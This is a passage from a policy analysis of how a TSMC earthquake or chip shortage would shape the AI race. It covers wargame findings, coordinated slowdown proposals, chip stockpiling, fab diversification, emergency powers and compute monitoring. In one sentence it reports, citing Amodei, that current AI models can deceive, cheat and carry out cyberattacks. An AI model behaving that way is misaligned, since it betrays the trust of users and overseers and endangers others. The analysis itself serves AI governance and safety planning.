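Most games had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players competed hard for compute, researchers and data. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese team seized TSMC's plants by force, which set the American companies back considerably. In some games, China also gained compute by restarting the plants. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that supply disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it and led to instability and mistrust.

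The games give little reason to expect developers to slow down voluntarily. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team chose to. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously but neglected it themselves until the last turns. In the few games where governments agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually broke the agreement. Games tended to end better when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems.

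But the games did not test what happens after an earthquake. Their chip shortages came mainly from blockades and invasions, so players had good reason to mistrust whoever had caused them. Nobody causes an earthquake, so there might be much less mistrust after one.

The games are also weaker evidence than 43 independent, realistic tests would be. If no team waited in 43 such tests, that would put the chance of waiting below about 7%. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote down its lessons. They completed written records for only 17 of the games and relied partly on memory for the others. Their rules made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and the designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. Most players came from Europe or North America, including those who played the Chinese government. No one risked real money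 or a real catastrophe, so players could have been either more reckless or more high-minded than actual executives.

### Could a shared delay ease the race?

A chip shortage could give safety researchers extra time with existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that such time might be more useful now than in 2023, when he thinks models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment (making AI systems act as intended).

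Most chip disasters would give them much less time than that. By the earlier estimates, half a year without any new AI chips would delay the frontier by three to six months. Only losing most of Taiwan's leading-edge output for several years could cause the delay Amodei has in mind.

Developers would also have to use the time well. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the same knowledge makes a technology both safer and more powerful, so a shortage that slowed all learning would not improve safety. Even successful safety research can backfire in that model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both players avoid the most powerful version of the technology if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, they always use it. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, though a larger cut would bring it down again.

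A shared shortage might help more by making a slowdown easier to agree on. Normally, a developer that secretly broke a six-month pause could gain a lot. If its compute doubled every nine months, it would have 59% more by the end. With no new chips for sale, it could cheat only with the chips it already had, and inspectors would have fewer deliveries to track. The pause would also set honest developers back less, because the shortage would already have delayed some of their plans.

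Many people in the industry want the ability to slow down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. The letter describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among industry leaders, who increasingly thought that a slowdown might be necessary but could not risk slowing down alone.

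An earthquake at TSMC would slow every developer somewhat, so no American developer would have to slow down first. But developers would still lack a trusted way to check what their rivals were training, and the chip shortage would not affect all of them equally.

Amodei's November proposals would provide some of those tools. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. For comparison, losing half of new chip supply for six months would delay the frontier by about 40 to 80 days, but the delay would happen only once and nobody would check how developers used the time. Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither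 feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

Slowing down would benefit some developers more than others. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, still responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

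The kind of disaster would affect who was willing to sign an agreement to freeze the race. A company that had just lost its main data center would be reluctant to sign while it was behind, but its rivals might become more willing, since a freeze would protect their new lead. A shortage that hit everyone about equally would not create this problem, so it would be a better time to negotiate.

The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard matters for other agreements too. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is within a certain range. By changing the gap, a disaster could make such a pact possible or end one that was working.

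### When the chips come back

The main objection to this hopeful view is that the shortage would eventually end, and safety teams would go from a quiet period to a hectic one. If TSMC's output returned to its old path after a six-month halt, the world's AI compute would grow unusually fast. With a normal doubling time of nine months, the first doubling after the restart would take about 6.3 months, and compute would grow by 93% in the first half-year instead of the usual 59%.

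That faster growth alone would not cancel the delay, so the world would still reach every level of compute later than it would have without the earthquake. People would therefore have more time to finish safety research before a dangerous capability arrives. But the surge could shorten the time they have to study each new generation of models before the next one, and if safety depends more on that, they could end up worse off.

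Ideas could pile up as well as chips, because researchers would spend the shortage looking for better algorithms and then try them all on the new machines. OpenAI's sudden gains in pretraining in 2026 may have been an example. If so, part of the time gained during a lull can disappear within months.

Subsidies could eventually leave the world with more AI compute than if the disaster had never happened. Governments would probably respond to an earthquake at Tainan by paying for more fabs elsewhere. Suppose these fabs raised the supply of AI chips to 20% above the industry's pre-disaster plans three years after the start of a six-month halt. The installed stock would by then be less than 4% below its old trend, and the extra chips would close that gap in a little over two months and then push the stock above the trend.

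If TSMC had instead restarted from a lower base, output would be only 63% of the old plan. Adding a fifth would raise it to 76%, so the stock would stay below trend. A surge above the old trend is therefore more likely after a moderate disaster that frightens governments than after one that wrecks much of the industry.

Stockpiling chips would slow AI development slightly before a disaster, because nobody would be using the stored chips. During a shortage, a company with a stockpile could keep growing while its rivals could not. It could use that lead to be more careful, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, or its rivals could become desperate, like the laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Secret stockpiles would also make any agreement harder to verify.

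A supply shock would not commit anyone to slowing down. Developers would know that chip supply was going to recover, and each would want to be ready first. To turn a temporary shortage into a lasting slowdown, they would have to reach an agreement before the recovery. If the fabs halted for six months, deliveries of new machines would recover roughly eleven months after the earthquake, which is a short time to pass legislation or negotiate a treaty. Amodei's November proposals came four months after the employees' letter, and he calls them "an early outline".

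## What would limit the damage?

The most useful protections for the next few years are fairly cheap. Fabs can keep spare parts, and companies can build data centers far enough apart that one disaster cannot stop them all. New fabs outside Taiwan would protect against much larger losses, but TSMC cannot yet package AI chips in Arizona, and Taiwan will probably remain essential until about 2030. Stockpiling finished AI chips is poor insurance because they lose value quickly.

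The entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Measure | Shock it covers | Cost | Time needed | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan | Long stoppage in Taiwan | Billions of dollars a year | 2–3 years per fab; about 2030 for a full chain | Mainly helps American developers |
| Spare parts and materials | Repairable damage to fabs | Tens of millions of dollars | Months | Helps nearly everyone |
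| Stored AI chips | Any break in new supply | About a quarter of their price each year | Short, if anyone will sell them | Helps whoever owns them |
| Several data center regions | Loss of one site | Slower links, more staff and permits | 1–2 years | Keeps the order of developers steadier |
| Agreements to lend compute | Loss of one site | Little until someone needs it | Months of negotiation | Helps the victim keep its place |
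| Insurance | Damage to a site | Yearly premiums | Weeks to months | Helps developers with little cash |
| Emergency allocation | Long chip shortage | Delays for other customers | Days to weeks, where a law exists | Favors a government's chosen users |

### Arizona in late 2026

TSMC has one working fab in Phoenix. The production dates below come mainly from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026), and the equipment move-in dates from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

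| Plant | Generation | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4-nanometer | Working | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3-nanometer | Receiving equipment | Second half of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2-nanometer and its successor, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | 2-nanometer and A16 | Early construction | No public date |
| Fab 5 | Not announced | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | No public date |
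| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No public date |

The second fab is now scheduled to start earlier than planned. An earlier US government summary from NIST, the national standards agency, gave its starting date as 2028. In October 2026 TSMC said the fab would start in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Arizona's output is still small. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle* puts it at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. TrendForce reported that TSMC as a whole could be starting more than 260,000 wafers a month in its 2- and 3-nanometer generations by early in the fourth quarter of 2026. Arizona makes neither generation yet. It would have only 4% to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge output even if Taiwan made no 5-nanometer wafers, so its true share is lower. Much of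 Arizona's output also goes into phones and other devices. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026.

AI chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan for packaging. In April 2026 TSMC confirmed that it had started early work on a packaging plant in Arizona, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until that plant opens, an earthquake that closed TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan would leave processors made in Arizona unpackaged and unusable.

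TSMC's full plan for the United States is much larger, with $265 billion committed to 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to NIST. Once TSMC finishes the fabs it has announced, Arizona should have around 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. But TSMC is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan. They include another 3-nanometer fab at Tainan, the site that matters most for AI chips, which is due in the first half of 2028.

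### What would a second location buy?

Suppose Arizona made 30% of the world's AI chips and could package them locally, and every plant in Taiwan stopped for six months. If computing capacity normally doubles every nine months, the world would end the stoppage 3.9 months behind where it would otherwise have been, instead of six months behind without Arizona's output. Arizona could do little more than keep making its usual share. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) reports that customers have already booked the full capacity of four US fabs, three of which have yet to open.

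This protection is expensive. TSMC forecast in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its new overseas fabs would lower gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. At the third quarter's revenue of $46.7 billion, a 2.5-point drop comes to about $4.7 billion a year. The US government has also promised $6.6 billion in subsidies for the first three Arizona fabs.

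Earthquakes alone would hardly justify that cost. In the earlier example, the annual chance of a long stoppage at Tainan was between 0.15% and 0.75%. At those odds, the overseas fabs would have to prevent between $620 billion and $3.1 trillion of losses per stoppage to be worth $4.7 billion a year. The probabilities are only illustrative, but the result suggests why governments talk much more about war than about earthquakes when they pay for fabs.

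Stratechery doubts that even the danger of war will persuade chip buyers to pay for a second supplier, but expects that TSMC's inability to make enough chips will. There are some signs of this in packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that its packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed EMIB-T, a rival packaging method from Intel. A second packaging supplier would be especially valuable after a disaster, since AI companies already use nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Changing the manufacturer of the processor itself takes longer, about five years by Wei's estimate.

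The new locations have hazards of their own. Phoenix has far fewer damaging earthquakes than Taiwan, but its desert fabs depend on a stressed water supply and on a power grid that has to withstand extreme summer heat. TSMC plans to open a plant there in 2028 that will let it recycle at least 90% of its water. A long regional blackout could still stop every Arizona fab at once. Kumamoto has destructive earthquakes, including recent ones. The plan can work despite these hazards as long as no single disaster can hit both Taiwan and either new location.

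### What is worth storing?

A finished AI chip earns nothing in a warehouse, and it loses value as newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. TSMC also has reason to discourage stockpiles during a shortage. Wei told investors that the company checks its customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in inventory.

A simple test for any reserve is how much it would have to save in a disaster to pay for itself:

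required saving = yearly cost of holding it ÷ yearly chance of needing it

Matsuoka's figures imply that an Nvidia GB300 costs about $82,700 and has a working life of four years. A year in storage therefore wastes about a quarter of its value, or $20,700. If the chance of a long shortage is 0.75% a year, the stored chip would have to gain $2.8 million in value when the shortage came, or 33 times its price, to make up for that loss. At a chance of 5% a year, it would still have to gain five times its price. Chips can lose value more slowly when they are scarce, as they are now, but the owner then also gives up more rent by storing them.

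Spare parts do much better on the same test. Suppose TSMC keeps an extra $50 million of quartz tubes, pumps and other parts for Tainan, and that financing, storing and replacing them costs 10% a year, or $5 million. If Tainan brings in 30% of TSMC's revenue, that is about $150 million a day. Parts that shortened a long stoppage by one week would save roughly $1.1 billion in sales, assuming TSMC could not make those sales later. With a 0.75% chance of such a stoppage each year, the parts would save an average of about $8 million a year, more than the $5 million they cost. The cost of the parts, Tainan's share of revenue and the week saved are invented. But the calculation also leaves out customers' losses and the parts' value after the smaller earthquakes that break quartz every few years.

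Other supplies vary in how long they can be stored. Blank silicon wafers keep well in sealed containers, and the same wafers can be used for several generations of chips. Many gases keep for a long time in cylinders, though liquid helium slowly boils away. Photoresists last only months. Spare parts for EUV machines would be among the most valuable supplies after a severe earthquake, but few are available, and other fabs cannot use the ones that TSMC stores.

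A chip designer could also stockpile processors that have been tested but not packaged, before it has paid for memory and assembly. The stockpile would allow accelerator production to continue for a while after a fab stopped, but it would be useless if the packaging plant stopped. These processors would go out of date almost as fast as finished accelerators, so a few weeks' supply makes more sense than a year's. TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but much of that was presumably wafers still being processed in its fabs, where an earthquake that stopped the fabs could also ruin the wafers.

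The best reserve of AI chips may be chips that are already in use. Cloud companies sell some capacity at a discount on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. In an emergency, they could give that capacity to a developer that had lost a site, and they would earn money from it until then.

### Spreading data centers

Dividing compute among more sites makes a crippling loss much less likely, though it does not reduce the average loss. Suppose each site has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a disaster. A developer with all its compute at one site has a 1% chance of losing all of it. With four equal sites whose risks are independent, it has a 3.9% chance of losing at least a quarter of its compute but only a 0.06% chance of losing half or more. A developer can usually recover within months from losing a quarter of its compute, as new chips arrive, so its rivals would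 gain less.

The sites have to be far enough apart for this to work, unlike Google's three in central Ohio, which share a regional grid.

Developers keep building very large sites anyway, because chips in one place can exchange data faster, and one large power supply may be easier to arrange than five smaller ones. Some planned campuses would use more than five gigawatts, nearly as much as New York City uses on average, according to *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026). Size also makes sites less reliable, because hundreds of thousands of chips raise and lower their power use in unison during training. Malik reports that these swings wear out cooling equipment, and the batteries and generators a site needs in a blackout, far sooner than operators expected.

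Developers could also agree in advance to lend one another compute, much as electric utilities send repair crews to their neighbors after a storm. If Anthropic had lost New Carlisle in December 2025, the other four leading American developers could have replaced all 470,000 H100-equivalents by lending 10% of their own compute. No such agreement is publicly known. Issues of price, trade secrets and competition law would be hard to settle, and a borrower might need weeks to adapt its software to a different type of chip. But an agreement would be easiest to negotiate now, before anyone knows who will need help.

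Insurance provides money but not chips, which may be scarce after a disaster. It is most useful to a developer that could find replacement compute but could not otherwise afford it.

The largest sites are also hard to insure in full. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. If each chip there does the work of 2.5 H100s and costs as much as a GB300, the hardware alone is worth about $34 billion. Few insurers would want to cover that much at one site, so many would have to share the risk. Policies also often have lower limits for earthquakes and floods. Cover for income lost when a supplier stops production is usually even more limited, so developers are largely uninsured against a long stoppage at TSMC. Insurers could also help by charging less to cover compute that is spread out.

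### Emergency powers

Several governments could influence who gets scarce chips, but mostly only in their own territory.

The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national-defense orders first, and it defines national defense to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. To control the general distribution of a product in the civilian market, the president must first find that the product is scarce and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without serious disruption. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

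The European Union's 2023 Chips Act lets EU governments declare a chip crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then require certain plants, mainly ones that accepted this duty in return for special status or public support, to prioritize orders for critical sectors. It can also buy chips on behalf of member states. Europe makes hardly any AI accelerators, so these powers would help hospitals and carmakers more than AI developers.

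Japan relies more on subsidies. Its 2022 economic security law treats chips as critical goods and supports domestic production and stockpiles. Companies that take its subsidies for advanced fabs, including TSMC's in Kumamoto, must keep producing for at least ten years and try to raise output when supply is tight.

Taiwan's president can issue an emergency decree, which the legislature must confirm within ten days. Lee Teng-hui issued one after the 1999 earthquake, which let the government requisition property and skip some legal procedures during relief work. A new decree could speed up repairs to the fabs' power and water. Using it that way would be politically difficult if homes still lacked them. No known Taiwanese rule specifies which customers TSMC should serve first.

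None of these laws reserves compute for AI safety work. The closest proposals concern money. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI voluntarily promised 20% of its compute for safety work but later abandoned the promise, which did not cover shortages.

A guarantee that protects safety work only in emergencies would require little compute. If safety work uses 2.5% of a developer's compute, as in the earlier example, and the developer loses 39% of its compute, protecting all the safety work would take only about 4% of what was left. A government or cloud company could make this guarantee a condition of priority access to chips. Deciding what counts as safety work would be hard, because a developer could relabel ordinary research to keep its chips.

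### Would a safer supply be harder to control?

The concentration that makes AI chips vulnerable to disasters also makes them easier to monitor. Akimitsu cites a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which argues that compute is unusually easy to govern because large data centers are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count chips, and only a few companies can make them. Export controls already depend on these features, and so would most plans to verify an international slowdown.

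Akimitsu's concentration scores give an idea of how few companies a regulator would need to watch. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score:

| Stage | Score | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
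| Use of AI models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

Counting accelerators as they leave a packaging plant is much simpler than tracking them through every cloud company. If several independent supply chains made AI chips, a regulator would need cooperation from all of them, and a buyer refused by one could try another.

The case for spreading production rests on evidence that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the missing part was hard to replace (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016). AI accelerators are extremely hard to replace. A single supplier is also a fragile source of leverage. If TSMC stopped production for a year, the United States could no longer use access to new chips as a bargaining tool, while China would still have its own fabs. Whoever controls a bottleneck can use it for commercial or political advantage as well as for safety.

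Much of the conflict disappears if the same few companies build in more places. When TSMC opens a fab in Arizona, an earthquake in Taiwan becomes less damaging, but the chips still come from TSMC and officials can still count them. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas, and Wallstreetcn reports that it is discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk is planning, on the condition that TSMC runs it. Adding Intel or Samsung as a second source would make monitoring somewhat harder, but three companies are still few enough to inspect. A complete Chinese supply chain would weaken outside control far more, and China is building one whether or not TSMC spreads out.

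Data centers involve a similar choice. A training run spread over hundreds of small buildings would be hard to destroy. It would also be hard to find, because analysts locate today's largest sites partly from satellite images and power permits. But a developer gets most of the protection from its first few extra sites, and if it split a million chips among four sites, each would still be big enough to spot in satellite images.
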